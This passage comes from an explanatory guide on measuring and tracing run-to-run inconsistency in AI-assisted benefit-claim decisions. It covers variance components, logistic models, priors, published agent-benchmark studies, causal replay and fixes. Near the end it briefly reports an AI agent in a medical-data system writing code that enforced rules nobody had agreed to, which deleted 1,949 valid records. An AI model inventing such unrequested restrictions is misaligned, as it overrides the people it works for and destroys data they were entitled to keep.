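Many workflows produce only a decision, with no score. The simplest approach, a linear analysis, records "approve" as 1 and "refer" as 0 and then proceeds as above. Its weakness is that it uses a single average noise figure for all claims, although the noise in a yes-or-no outcome depends on how likely the outcome is. If a claim has a probability p of approval, the variance between its runs is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a claim approved half the time but only about 0.01 for one approved 99% of the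 time.

A logistic mixed model instead applies the sum of effects to the log-odds of approval:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = overall average + case + model + workflow + configuration + interactions

"Mixed" means that the model combines fixed quantities, such as the overall average, with effects that it treats as random draws. We can picture each run as adding random error to a hidden score, and the result is an approval if the total is above zero. The error follows a standard logistic distribution, which has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. We set this variance in advance instead of estimating it from the data, and it determines the unit for everything else in the model.

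Shares of variance on the two scales can differ widely. In this invented example, half the claims are in group A and half in group B, and nothing else varies except noise:

| Approval rate, group A | Approval rate, group B | Share due to cases, linear | Share due to cases, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 4% | 30% |
| 50% | 92% | 21% | 30% |

In both rows, the odds of approval are 11 times as high in group B, so the logistic share is the same. The linear share is much smaller in the first row because, when the outcome is nearly certain, even a large change in the odds changes the number of approvals only slightly.

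Hardy and colleagues found a large gap between linear and logistic estimates on SciCode, a test of scientific programming on which every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks. In the linear analysis, 58% of the variance was residual, meaning noise and anything else the analysis could not separate, and 24% was due to differences between tasks. In the logistic analysis, those shares were 15% and 77%.

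Hardy and colleagues conclude that linear analyses of pass-or-fail results overstate noise. That is fair if the aim is to measure how much cases or models differ in their underlying tendencies. But a claimant receives a decision, and if her claim has a 60% chance of approval, chance matters to her even if its share is small on the log-odds scale. The office can use the logistic model to compare sources, then convert the results back into approval probabilities and flip rates before reporting how often decisions change. Hardy and colleagues themselves switch to the linear scale to assess whether scores are dependable in absolute terms.

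Where a score exists, the office should analyse the score rather than the decision. Converting the score to a decision discards useful information, since claims scoring 61 and 99 both become 1.

### Three workflows are very few

The office's estimate of 9 for the workflow component is based on three workflow averages, roughly 52, 55 and 58. If workflow effects follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the component runs from about 2 to 373, which is a standard deviation of 1.5 to 19 points. The second calculation gives an index of 0.65 at the low end of the interval and 0.19 at the high end.

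More repeats would barely help, because the office would still have only three workflows. If ten workflows had given the same mean square, the interval would be about 4 to 31. The case component, estimated from 50 claims, has an interval of 79 to 184. The case-by-workflow component also has a fairly narrow interval, 15 to 28, because each claim provides evidence about it. The estimate of the generalizability coefficient is therefore more precise than that of the index, which includes the workflow component.

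The scarcity affects published work too. Hardy and colleagues had 13 scaffolds, 11 of which appeared on only one benchmark. They estimated the standard deviation between scaffolds at 0.79 on the log-odds scale, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 1.74.

Software can also understate the uncertainty. AIMS Foundations' code calculates intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeating the analysis on many random resamples of the data. It resamples only "subjects", which in the office's study would be the claims. Every resample would include the same three workflows, so the interval for the workflow component would leave out the main source of uncertainty, which is that the study has only three workflows.

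One option is Bayesian estimation, which combines the data with a prior, a statement made in advance of how plausible each possible value is. The office might consider it unlikely that approved workflows differ with a standard deviation of more than 10 points. A half-normal prior (the right-hand half of a bell curve) with a scale of 5 points expresses this, and it narrows the interval from 1.5–19 points to about 1.5–9. With a scale of 10 points, the upper end is about 15. With three workflows, the result clearly depends heavily on the prior, so the office should report the prior and show how the interval changes under different ones.

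Statisticians disagree about which shape of prior is best. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, showed that the inverse-gamma, then a popular choice, could cause serious problems. For data with few groups, he recommended the half-t family, which gives more probability to large values than the half-normal does. Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, argued that the default should be the half-Cauchy, a member of that family. By 2018, the preference on Gelman's blog had moved to the half-normal (*How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*).

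The scale of the prior can matter as much as its shape. Hardy and colleagues used a half-t prior with a scale of 2.5, which is reasonable for log-odds. They kept the same prior for a linear analysis of results recorded as 0 or 1, where no standard deviation can exceed 0.5. On a software benchmark with two scaffolds, the scaffold accounted for 65% of the variance in that analysis, compared with 25% in the ordinary linear analysis. The prior probably explains much of the difference.

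If the office will only ever use these three workflows, it can also treat the workflow as a fixed facet and compare the three averages directly, without estimating how much workflows vary in general. With the same 600 runs, it can estimate the difference between any two averages to within about two points. Quality Magazine gives similar advice for factories, where someone who has only two gauges and mainly wants to compare them should treat the gauge as fixed.

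### Negative estimates

An estimate of a variance can be negative even though the variance itself can't. If the case-by-workflow mean square had been 8 instead of 90, the estimated component would have been (8 − 10) ÷ 4, or −0.5. This usually means the true value is close to zero and the estimate fell below zero by chance.

Smith and Kline (2025), in *Unbalanced and Missing Data Generalizability Analyses*, work through a classic 1953 example, the butterfat production of 57 cows from four herds and three sires, in which many combinations of herd, sire and year are missing. The method they demonstrate handles these gaps, whereas AIMS Foundations' code stops with an error if even one combination is empty. The estimated variances are −164 for the herd-by-sire interaction, 4,531 for herds and 2,950 for error. Smith and Kline report that the interaction accounts for 30% of the variance, but that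 is the error term's share, and the interaction's share is zero.

The usual remedy is to replace a negative estimate with zero, as Brennan does for one of the blood pressure components. This is harmless for a value like −0.5, as long as the office reports it. A large negative value is more worrying because it may mean that the sum of effects doesn't describe the data well.

Ordinary logistic software has a less visible version of the problem, because it often estimates a variance as exactly zero. For the programming-contest benchmark with many missing combinations, Hardy and colleagues used such software and got a share of 0% for both models and scaffolds. A Bayesian analysis of the same data gave 5% for models and 9% for scaffolds. Bayesian estimates of a variance are never negative, and the interval shows how far above zero the component might be. However, the average estimate is above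 zero even when a source has no effect.

### Models that nobody drew at random

The theory assumes that the models, workflows and configurations in the study are random samples from all the acceptable ones, but an office normally tests the models its supplier offers or a colleague recommended. Brennan concedes that the assumption is "seldom if ever literally true", but he considers it a useful idealization in most circumstances.

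That defence is stronger for some facets than for others. If several staff members independently write prompts to the same policy, their wordings are a plausible sample of those the office might have used. Results from three models by one supplier are weak evidence about other suppliers' models, and a small variance among the three may only reflect how closely related they are. The office should list the options it tested and limit its claim to options like those. Where no wider group makes sense, it should treat the facet as fixed.

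The choice between fixed and random effects has to match the calculation. Smith and Kline warn that their method assumes every effect is random, and that treating a fixed effect as random biases the other estimates. Brennan adds that some general statistics programs define fixed effects differently from generalizability theory, so an analyst can't copy those programs' variance components directly into the formulas above. When no data are missing, the simplest method is to estimate every effect as random and then move components from error to signal, as in the table of fixed facets. *Confidence Intervals in a Gauge R&R Study with Fixed Operators* (Daniels, Burdick and Quiroz, 2005) develops a method for calculating intervals in two-factor studies where the operators are fixed.

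### Shares depend on the mix of cases

Like the intraclass correlation, both coefficients depend on the mix of claims. If the office repeated the second calculation using only borderline claims, the case component might be 20 instead of 100. With the same error variance of 60, the index would drop from 0.625 to 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25. Adding obviously urgent and obviously trivial claims would raise the index without making the system's decisions more consistent.

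Hardy and colleagues describe the same effect on leaderboards. When the leading models are nearly equal, a benchmark will rank them unreliably even if it would easily separate models that differ more in ability.

The office should therefore repeat the study when the mix of claims changes, and report the error in points beside any share. An officer looking at a score of 63 needs to know the error in points, which is 7.7 for both samples in this example. The error can also change with the mix if some kinds of claim are harder to score consistently, just as the blood pressure readings taken at home were less consistent. If the office suspects that claims from self-employed people are scored less consistently, it should estimate their components separately.

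## What comparisons of models, workflows and configurations have found

In the claims office's invented figures, workflows caused the most disagreement, models came next, and repeat noise caused less than either. Researchers have estimated how much disagreement some of these sources cause in real systems, but no study covers all of them. Each estimate depends on what the researchers varied and how often they repeated a run.

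### Ranking products and ranking models

The largest analysis, by Hardy and colleagues, mainly uses data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public record of agent tests that a Princeton University group maintains. These data cover 29,923 runs of 54 models in 13 scaffolds, on 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks, with each run scored as a success or a failure.

The claims office counts differences between models as error because it wants to tell claims apart. In a leaderboard, those differences are the signal because the purpose is to compare models, and tasks and scaffolds are conditions that may vary. A high generalizability coefficient for a leaderboard means that the ranking would stay much the same under other conditions.

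Hardy and colleagues calculated this coefficient for two kinds of ranking. The first ranks complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold, so every difference between systems counts as signal, including how well the model suits its scaffold. The second ranks the models themselves, so only differences that persist across scaffolds count.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | Ranking systems | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
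|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
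| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

An office buying a finished product, scaffold included, can rely on the ranking of systems, at least for tasks like those in the benchmark. But if it wants to put a model into its own workflow, it needs the ranking of models, which is much less reliable on most of these benchmarks.

The high figures for systems also depend on averaging over many tasks, 165 in the case of GAIA's 0.990. By the same formula, a ranking based on one GAIA task would have a coefficient of about 0.4. A claimant has only one claim, so a figure like 0.990 is no evidence that the decision on it would be stable.

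### When another scaffold gives another ranking

To measure how far a ranking depends on the scaffold, Hardy and colleagues introduce inter-scaffold reliability. They compare two scaffolds in the way an exam board might compare two examiners. The models are the candidates, and both examiners set the same n tasks. Writing V for variance again:

inter-scaffold reliability = [V(model) + V(task × model)/n] ÷ [V(model) + V(task × model)/n + V(model × scaffold) + V(residual)/n]

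The numerator contains what the two scaffolds have in common, including any advantage a model has on particular tasks, since both scaffolds use the same tasks. The denominator adds what can differ between them, mainly the extra help a scaffold gives some models but not others. A scaffold that improves every model equally doesn't change the ratio.

The result is roughly the correlation to expect between the models' scores in one scaffold and their scores in another. It ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. The 95% intervals are wide (0.004 to 0.577 and 0.631 to 0.947, respectively), so the exact values deserve little weight. But the intervals don't overlap, so the scaffold probably matters more on some benchmarks than on others.

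Scaffolds also affected which tasks an agent solved. Overall, scaffolds and models differed by similar amounts, with standard deviations of 0.79 and 0.78 on the log-odds scale. On individual tasks, the standard deviation was 1.03 for scaffold effects and 0.88 for model effects. Hardy and colleagues estimated an 84% probability that scaffolds have the larger task-by-task effect. Two scaffolds can therefore have the same success rate but succeed on different tasks, just as two claims workflows with the same approval rate could approve different people.

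### What more tasks can't fix

If a ranking is unreliable, the obvious remedy is a longer test. The last column of the table shows how little this would help. Even with unlimited tasks of the same kind, the coefficient for ranking models would rise by at most 0.097, on τ-bench Airline. Extra tasks average out the luck of which tasks the test contains, but every one of them runs in the same scaffold and repeats the same advantage for the same models. The coefficient can't rise above

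V(model) ÷ [V(model) + V(model × scaffold)/number of scaffolds]

The published figures match this formula for a single scaffold, so it can be used to estimate the effect of adding a second. On GAIA, averaging each model over two scaffolds would raise the coefficient from 0.318 to about 0.48 with the same 165 tasks, while unlimited tasks in one scaffold would raise it to only 0.325.

Using more varied tasks also helps when the aim is to rank models across many kinds of work. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise the coefficient from about 0.44 to 0.75. They estimate that 14 tasks per benchmark would give a coefficient of about 0.71 and cost $8,144, whereas the full set of tests cost more than $47,000.

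These savings depend heavily on CORE-Bench Hard, which separates the models best. Without it, the projected signal-to-noise ratio fell below the range that Hardy and colleagues use as a minimum standard. Adding a benchmark on which all models perform alike would increase the cost and provide very little information.

### What the leaderboard can't show

Each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, usually a general-purpose one and one or two that specialists designed for that benchmark. The contrast between them may therefore be sharper than between two workflows that one office would consider. Hardy and colleagues rule out causal claims about replacing one scaffold with another.

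Because the leaderboards rarely repeat a combination of task, model and scaffold, the residual mixes repeat noise with the interaction of the three. When Hardy and colleagues repeated the analysis with one model left out each time, tasks accounted for about 33% of the variance, benchmarks for 26%, models for 3% and the residual for 24%. A logistic analysis sets the residual variance in advance, so the residual's share changes only when the other components grow or shrink. The 24% is therefore not a measurement of noise, and the analysis has no separate term that would show whether the agents were more erratic.

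Hardy and colleagues also calculated the index of dependability, which was near zero on several benchmarks. They conclude that the data don't support absolute scores. The conclusion may be right, but the index values are probably too low, because they come from the Bayesian linear analysis with the overly wide prior. On GAIA, the scaffold accounts for 47% of the variance in that analysis, compared with 4% in the ordinary linear analysis, and the inflated estimate lowers the index.

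### Failed attempts and real ones

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran every combination five times, so they could directly estimate how much results varied between repeated runs. Their agents worked on four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies (a guide to their distance) from images. Researchers had already published a specialist model for each task, and the agent had to work out whether and how to use it.

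One study used a single scaffold and varied how much the agent was told, how it reasoned, how firmly the prompt asked it to check its answer, how long it could run, and which of three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model it used. This gave 432 combinations and a total of 8,640 runs across four tasks.

About 19% of the runs reached the time limit without submitting an answer and received no score. Others finished but scored little or no better than a trivial answer would have, for example because the agent used the wrong specialist model. Wiedmann and colleagues treat these as runs without a genuine attempt.

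Analysing such runs together with the rest is misleading. Suppose five runs score the urgency of a hypothetical claim at 70, 71, 69, 70 and 0, and the 0 comes from a run that opened an empty file. The standard deviation is 31 points, but without the failed run it is less than one point. Variance squares each score's distance from the average, so one extreme score can outweigh all the others. A manager who saw only the 31 might conclude that the workflow can't judge urgency, when it judges urgency very consistently and occasionally fails to read the file.

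The remedy is to measure first how often runs produce a genuine attempt, and then how much the scores of those attempts vary. The table gives both measurements, and the share of variance due to repeat noise before and after removing the failed attempts.

| Task | Completed runs without a genuine attempt | Noise share, all completed runs | Noise share, genuine attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy redshift | 53.8% | 67% | 64% |
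| DNA promoters | 0.5% | 52% | 50% |
| RNA folding | 8.7% | 54% | 65% |
| Astronomy questions | 4.7% | 71% | 93% |
| All except astronomy | 20.6% | 61% | 54% |

Failed attempts made noise look more important than it was among real attempts for the three pooled tasks, but less important on RNA folding and the astronomy questions. Some combinations fail more often than others, which creates differences between combinations. Removing the failures removes those differences, so noise makes up more of the remaining variation.

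In the two-part analysis, Wiedmann and colleagues judge whether an attempt was genuine by its score, so an agent that tried hard and did very badly counts as not having tried. They acknowledge that selecting runs by their result can also distort the variance, so they report both versions. The pooled noise share stayed between 53% and 55% when they moved the cutoff, but on the galaxy task it fell from 64% to 47% when they doubled the margin a run had to clear. Neither version includes the runs that timed out, which were 38% of the total on RNA folding.

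### Instructions, time and the size of the model

The amount of noise depended strongly on what the agent was told. On the galaxy task, agents that received a full recipe reproduced the specialist's published performance in every completed run. Among agents that received at most the name of the right specialist, 84% to 92% of completed runs contained no genuine attempt by the definition above, so an average noise figure across both groups would not describe either one.

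Information also had the largest effect on scores. Wiedmann and colleagues divided the gap between the best and worst setting of each factor by the typical standard deviation of repeated runs. On the three pooled tasks, the result was between 1.5 and 1.9 for information and between 0.2 and 1.3 for model size. But they had varied information from nothing to a complete recipe, and the models all came from one family. An office choosing between two reasonable prompts should expect a much smaller effect.

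The ranking of factors also changed with the model. When the experiment was repeated with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit mattered most and information came second. Among the Qwen models, extra time raised the largest model's score and lowered the smallest model's score. The smallest model's score dropped partly because weak runs that would have timed out now finished and entered the average.

Asking the agent to check its work made almost no difference. In about three quarters of runs, it checked only the format of its answer, however firmly the prompt was worded. When two of the models could call a tool that scored their answers, they checked them properly far more often and scored higher on every task. The tool compared their answers with the correct ones, which a real office wouldn't have at that stage, so the gain is an upper limit on what a checking tool might achieve.

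### Three verdicts on the same data

Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, measured how much a yes-or-no decision varied between repeated runs. Each agent received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight series that might predict them. It could build a forecasting model and had to decide whether that model would forecast better than the average of past returns. Liu generated the data and so knew which samples contained a real predictor.

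Forty samples went through each agent three times. Half contained no predictor, and half contained a weak one.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three runs agree, no predictor | 80% | 85% | 70% |
| All three runs agree, weak predictor | 85% | 70% | 70% |
| Two runs disagree | 12% | 15% | 20% |
| Share of variance due to repeat noise | 26% | 41% | 46% |

Sol's runs disagreed only a quarter more often than Opus's, but its noise share was more than 1.5 times as large because its verdicts varied less between samples.

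A fourth agent, the open model Qwen3-32B, was far less consistent. Its three runs agreed on 45% of the samples without a predictor and 15% of those with one, compared with the 25% expected from three coin tosses.

Changing the prompt could shift decisions much further. In a separate experiment, Liu added a sentence stating either that earlier research had found a real signal or that it had found very little chance of one. Opus predicted success in 61% of samples after the encouraging sentence and 32% after the discouraging one. For Terra, the figures were 87% and 34%.

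Another added sentence instructed the agents to predict success only if the evidence was statistically significant at the conventional 5% level. False alarms fell from 34% to 3% for Opus, from 20% to none for Sol and from 41% to 1% for Terra. Across the three agents, 100 decisions on samples without a predictor changed from yes to no, and none changed from no to yes. Random variation between repeated runs would have changed some decisions in each direction. The added sentence also made the agents miss more real predictors. Opus's detection rate fell from 74% to 45%, and Sol's fell further, from 59% to 6%.

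Liu describes the division of variance as exploratory, and with only 20 samples of each kind, the shares could easily be fairly inaccurate. OpenAI also supplied Sol and Terra under undated names, so the models behind them could have changed. When Liu reran Terra with its original prompt on the 80 samples with the stronger predictor, its detection rate fell from 84% to 71%. This is a net change of about ten samples, somewhat more than Terra's measured flip rate would usually produce, though it could still be due to chance rather than a changed model.

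### Essays scored in 24 ways

An office that trains its own scoring system makes technical choices that claimants never see. In *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, Gui (2026) treats such choices as a facet. Gui combined six text encoders, which turn an essay into numbers, with four methods of turning those numbers into a score. All 24 combinations scored two essays from each of 300 people taking an English exam.

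The overall index of dependability was about 0.76. Gui then divided the essays into three groups by entropy, a measure of how hard it is to predict the words in a text. The index was 0.88 for the most predictable essays, 0.87 for the middle group and 0.84 for the least predictable.

The three group values can all be above the overall 0.76 because they measure something different. The overall figure concerns people, so it counts topic-dependent differences between one person's two essays as error. The group values concern single essays, so they treat those differences as part of what the score should capture. The group values can be compared with one another, but not with the overall figure.

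The decline from 0.88 to 0.84 is small, but it means the ratio of error to signal is about 40% higher in the least predictable group. If averaging reduces all of the error equally, those essays would need about 40% more scoring combinations to be equally dependable. Gui cites a larger difference from an earlier study of automated scoring by Wilson, Chen and others (2019). To reach a reliability of 0.90, struggling writers had to write on four or five topics per genre, while other writers needed only two. An office could find similar differences between claims from employees and from self-employed people.

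Gui held the random seed constant during training. His figures therefore can't show whether training the same system again would change the scores.

### More sources in the formula than in the analysis

The formula in the Dice Roll protocol (2026) includes several sources of variance, but the model fitted to the data has only one random effect. The model can only separate the variance due to this effect from all the rest.

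Suppose the claims office drew a new model, workflow and configuration for every run, then fitted an effect only for claims. Using the invented figures from earlier, it would get about 100 for claims and 60 for everything else. Both numbers would be right, but the office couldn't tell from them that 29 of the 60 came from workflows and 10 from repeat noise. The protocol's figures also can't show how much each source in its formula contributes. Before using a published breakdown, a reader should check that the statistical model has a separate term for each source.

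### Reading the results together

| Study | Varied | Held fixed | Could not separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy and colleagues | Tasks, benchmarks, models (including reasoning effort), scaffolds | No common run configuration; they analysed existing records | Repeat noise from the interaction of task, model and scaffold; reasoning effort from the model |
| Wiedmann and colleagues | Information, reasoning, checking, time limit, model size; five repeats | Scaffold and, within each analysis, the task | The causes of repeat noise, such as sampling and a shared server; poor attempts from absent ones |
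| Liu | Data samples and, in separate experiments, the prompt; three repeats on 40 samples | Tools and number of steps allowed | Repeat noise from unannounced changes to two of the models |
| Gui | People, essay topics, encoders, scoring methods | Training procedure and random seed | Any effect of the seed |

The studies agree that the set-up around a model can matter as much as the model, and that the two interact. A scaffold helps some models more than others, extra time helps a large model but not a small one, and a stricter rule makes one model lose far more correct detections than another. An office therefore can't assume that the best model from one test and the best prompt from another will work best together. Where researchers repeated runs, repeat noise made up between a quarter and two thirds of the variance in most analyses.

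It would be wrong to average those shares into a typical value, because each one is a share of a different total. The claims office's repeat noise has a variance of 10 in all of these cases:

| What varies | Total variance | Share due to repeat noise |
|---|---|---|
| Claims, models, workflows and configurations | 160 | 6% |
| Claims only, in one approved set-up | 146 | 7% |
| Workflows only, on one typical claim | 39 | 26% |

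In Liu's study, each agent judged many samples in one set-up, so the shares resemble the case where only claims vary. Wiedmann and colleagues compared set-ups within each task, so their shares resemble the case where only workflows vary. The scales also differ, because Liu analysed yes-or-no decisions, Wiedmann and colleagues analysed scores, and Hardy and colleagues worked mainly in log-odds. Where flip rates exist, they are a better basis for an office to compare its own repeat noise with published results, because they don't depend on how many other things the researchers chose to vary, although they still depend on the mix of cases.

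## Tracing a disagreement to its cause and correcting it

Variance shares show which sources cause most of the disagreement across many claims. They can't explain why one woman's claim scored 63 on Monday and 58 on Tuesday, or what the office should change. To find that out, the office has to compare the two runs and then experiment on them:

1. Put the records of the two runs side by side.
2. Find the first step at which they differ.
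3. Replay the run up to that step, then let the workflow continue with one element taken from the other run.
4. Repeat each exchange several times, because repeat noise alone can change a decision.
5. Correct the cause, then test the correction on new claims.

### Exchanging one element at a time

Suppose the records of the woman's two runs look like this (all details are invented):

| Step | Monday | Tuesday |
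|---|---|---|
| Claim form and documents | Same | Same |
| Search query, written by the model | "hardship payment job loss" | "hardship payment loss of employment" |
| Policy passages returned | Five, including one on recent redundancy | Four of the same, plus one from a new leaflet |
| Income found | Same | Same |
| Score | 63 | 58 |
| Recommendation | Approve | Refer |

The first difference is the search query, which the model worded differently on Tuesday. But the search index had also changed, because a colleague uploaded a leaflet on Monday evening. Either change, or the two together, could explain why Tuesday's search missed the redundancy passage. The office has kept both queries and both versions of the index, so it runs each of the four combinations 20 times, from the search to the decision.

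| Query | Search index | Approvals in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's | Monday's | 17 |
| Tuesday's | Monday's | 16 |
| Monday's | Tuesday's | 7 |
| Tuesday's | Tuesday's | 6 |

Changing the index cuts approvals from 33 in 40 runs to 13 in 40. Changing the query cuts them from 24 to 22, which could easily be due to chance. The leaflet caused most of the difference, and the wording of the query was probably harmless.

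The top and bottom rows involve no exchange, so they show how much the outcome varies between runs under the same conditions. Under Monday's conditions, the claim still went to an officer in 3 of 20 runs, and under Tuesday's it was approved in 6 of 20. Running each combination only once could therefore have wrongly ruled out the leaflet as a cause.

Exchanges near the end of a run are also uninformative, because replacing Tuesday's score with Monday's would change the recommendation every time, whatever had lowered the score. The office should look for the earliest exchange that changes the approval rate. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes tracing an agent's failure as finding the earliest step responsible for it.

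Researchers have begun to automate such tests. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run, re-executes the later steps and checks whether the run now succeeds. It can also predict a repair's effect without re-executing the run, but this is weaker evidence because nobody has seen the repaired run finish. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the same model produce a step again and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts. Its developers tested it on artificial cases with known causes, which are likely to be simpler than real ones.

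### Why the first visible difference may not be the cause

If the office had not logged the version of its search index, the query would have been the only recorded difference before the passages changed. The office would probably have rewritten the instructions for writing queries, and the claim would have continued to score in the fifties.

*FedReady* (Xu, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of this kind. In this system, AI agents prepare medical data at many sites so the sites can train a model together without pooling their records. One agent wrote a training program that failed its tests. Because the failure appeared in that program, the agent revised it seven times, and every revision failed. The program had contained the required data fields from the start, but ordinary code elsewhere in the system had deleted them from the test data. Once the researchers corrected that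 code, the tests could run, and the training later succeeded.

In another incident, no step visibly failed. A component that summarised each site's files saw "seg" in a folder name and assumed the folder contained outlines drawn on images. Its summary left out the evidence that the images were sorted by diagnosis. An agent read the summary and reasonably replied that the site was unsuitable, so the system dropped 4,217 usable images and reported success. Studying the agent's reasoning would not have revealed the error, because the agent never saw the omitted evidence.

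Labels that mark where a run went wrong help investigators choose what to test. In *StructureClaw*, Qin, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents structural-engineering tasks, such as modelling and analysing a steel frame, and recorded the first stage at which each run broke the benchmark's rules. They warn that these labels "do not causally explain model reasoning". When agents had only general engineering guidance, 87% of runs produced a structural model, but only 25% produced one that matched the reference. The mismatch could have come from a misread request, poor guidance or a weak check.

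With specialised guidance, the share of runs that succeeded from start to finish rose from 22% to 83%. Qin and colleagues had changed the guidance, the choice of tools and the checks together, so they credit the whole set-up rather than any one part. They also tested a change to only the scaffold, replacing theirs with the general-purpose OpenClaw and keeping the engineering tools the same. With the model GLM-5.2, the average run took nearly twice as long, but success on the standard tasks hardly changed (97.3% and 96.7%), so the original scaffold probably contributed little to that model's success rate.

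An office could ask an AI model to read the two records and name the faulty step. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), such judgements can be unreliable when the records are long, and human labels are costly and often ambiguous. Jin and colleagues examined the numbers a language model computes while reading a record and found that these only weakly distinguished the steps that caused failures from the rest. Their method transforms the numbers to separate the steps better. Any of these methods can suggest a cause, but the office still has to swap the suspected element and see what happens.

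### Dividing the blame when two changes interact

Suppose the office later adopts a new model and a new workflow in the same month. The flip rate on its test claims rises from 4% to 15%, and managers want to know which change is to blame. The office runs the two missing combinations and gets these invented results:

| Flip rate | Old workflow | New workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4% | 5% |
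| New model | 6% | 15% |

The flip rate rises 11 points, from 4% to 15%, but how much of the rise is attributed to each change depends on which one the office counts first. If it counts the model first, the rate goes to 6% before reaching 15%, so the model seems to add 2 points and the workflow 9. If it counts the workflow first, the rate goes to 5% before reaching 15%, so the workflow seems to add 1 point and the model 10. A supplier and an in-house team could each choose the order that assigns them less of the increase, and both would be quoting correct figures.

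Averaging the two orders gives (2 + 10) ÷ 2 = 6 points for the model and (9 + 1) ÷ 2 = 5 points for the workflow. This average is called the Shapley value and comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a joint gain among players. *Causal Agent Replay* estimates it for steps that interact. Ten changes can be combined in 1,024 ways and made in more than 3.6 million orders, so software usually samples the orders.

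Separately, the two changes add only 2 points and 1 point, but together they add 11, so 8 points come from their interaction. This is the most useful fact in the table, and the average hides it. The Shapley value assigns half of the 8 points to each change, but that split is a convention that no experiment could confirm.

The office should therefore use the four flip rates to decide what to do. Restoring the old model would lower the rate from 15% to 5%, and restoring the old workflow would lower it to 6%. Either step would undo most of the damage, although from the shares of 6 and 5 the office would expect each to undo only about half.

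The office may also be able to keep both changes if it finds out how they clash. Perhaps the new workflow includes an instruction to consider "recent changes in circumstances". This phrase might have little effect on the old model but lead the new one to search for further evidence in some runs and not in others. The office could then replace the phrase with a list of the changes in circumstances that count, and measure the flip rate again.

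Doing any of this requires a fairly large test. With 200 claims run twice in each combination, the margin of error on the 8 points is roughly 7 points either way. With 1,000 claims, it is about 3 points.

### Matching the correction to the cause

| Cause of the disagreement | Correction | Example in the claims office |
|---|---|---|
| A version or setting changed without approval | Pin it | Freeze the search index and test each update before use |
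| The rule can be read in two ways | Clarify the rule | State whether a final payslip counts as current income |
| The model varies on a check that has an exact answer | Move the check into ordinary code | Let a program compare savings with the legal limit |
| The model misjudges some claims despite clear instructions | Change or retrain the model | Compare other models on claims from self-employed people |
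| Some claims remain unstable after other corrections | Send them to a person | Refer a claim if two runs disagree |

Pinning would have prevented the disagreement over the woman's claim, but it would not have shown which decision was right. The new leaflet may contain the current policy, in which case pinning the old index would make the workflow repeat outdated decisions. If senior officers decide that both passages matter, the office should change the search to return both and then pin the new version.

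**Clarifying a rule** can help a great deal, but it may introduce other errors. Palacios and colleagues used language models to remove identifying details from medical notes. With a basic prompt, the models missed many details specific to the hospital, such as its abbreviations and building names. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 61 of these, but it caught 48 of them when the prompt named the missed categories. However, the share of its removals that were correct fell from 88.1% to 80.7%, because it also removed more ordinary clinical text.

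Adding examples of text to leave alone brought that share back up to 82.9%. Some of the apparent mistakes were also correct. An expert reviewed 49 details that the models had removed and the human annotators had missed, and judged all 49 to be identifying. With the clearer prompt, though, the share of identifying details that MiniMax M2.5 found fell by 14 percentage points. Palacios and colleagues also tested 14 designs that used several model calls, and none had a better F1 than a single call with a well-specified prompt. Rewriting an ambiguous rule is therefore a better first step than adding another AI reviewer.

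**Ordinary code** gives the same result every time and suits any check that the office can state exactly. *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (Gheyi, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) compared code with AI models at finding "smells" in files that tell the software service GitHub which tasks to run automatically. Smells are patterns that may cause trouble, such as a task with no time limit. The main AI models were decision models, which answer a fixed question with a score rather than text.

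A conventional program reached an F1 of 97.3% on smells visible in one part of a file, compared with 82.3% for the decision model Jev 1.13. On smells that depend on context, the program reached 69.8% and Jev 62.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison covered only 46 files. It may also favour the program, because the researchers had to recover old versions of the files and kept only those on which the program gave the same output as it had originally.

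Code can also be consistently wrong. In the medical-data system, an agent wrote conversion code that enforced rules nobody had agreed to, and two sites lost a total of 1,949 valid records. The office should have someone check each coded rule against the policy.

**Changing the model** makes sense when the instructions are clear and the same weakness remains. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, gave 14 decision models the same task of choosing the better of two answers. Their accuracy on one test ranged from 67% to 85%. Reversing the order of the answers changed 39% of verdicts for the weakest model, Kev-4B, but only 8% to 13% for the strongest models. An office that found such a weakness in its own model could replace the model, or present the documents in both orders and average the scores. Retraining takes more work and requires many claims with decisions the office trusts. A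 replacement or retrained model may respond differently to the office's existing prompts.

**Sending claims to a person** is the most expensive correction on the list, and it makes the claimant wait. It best suits claims where the policy leaves real room for judgement.

### Testing a correction on new cases

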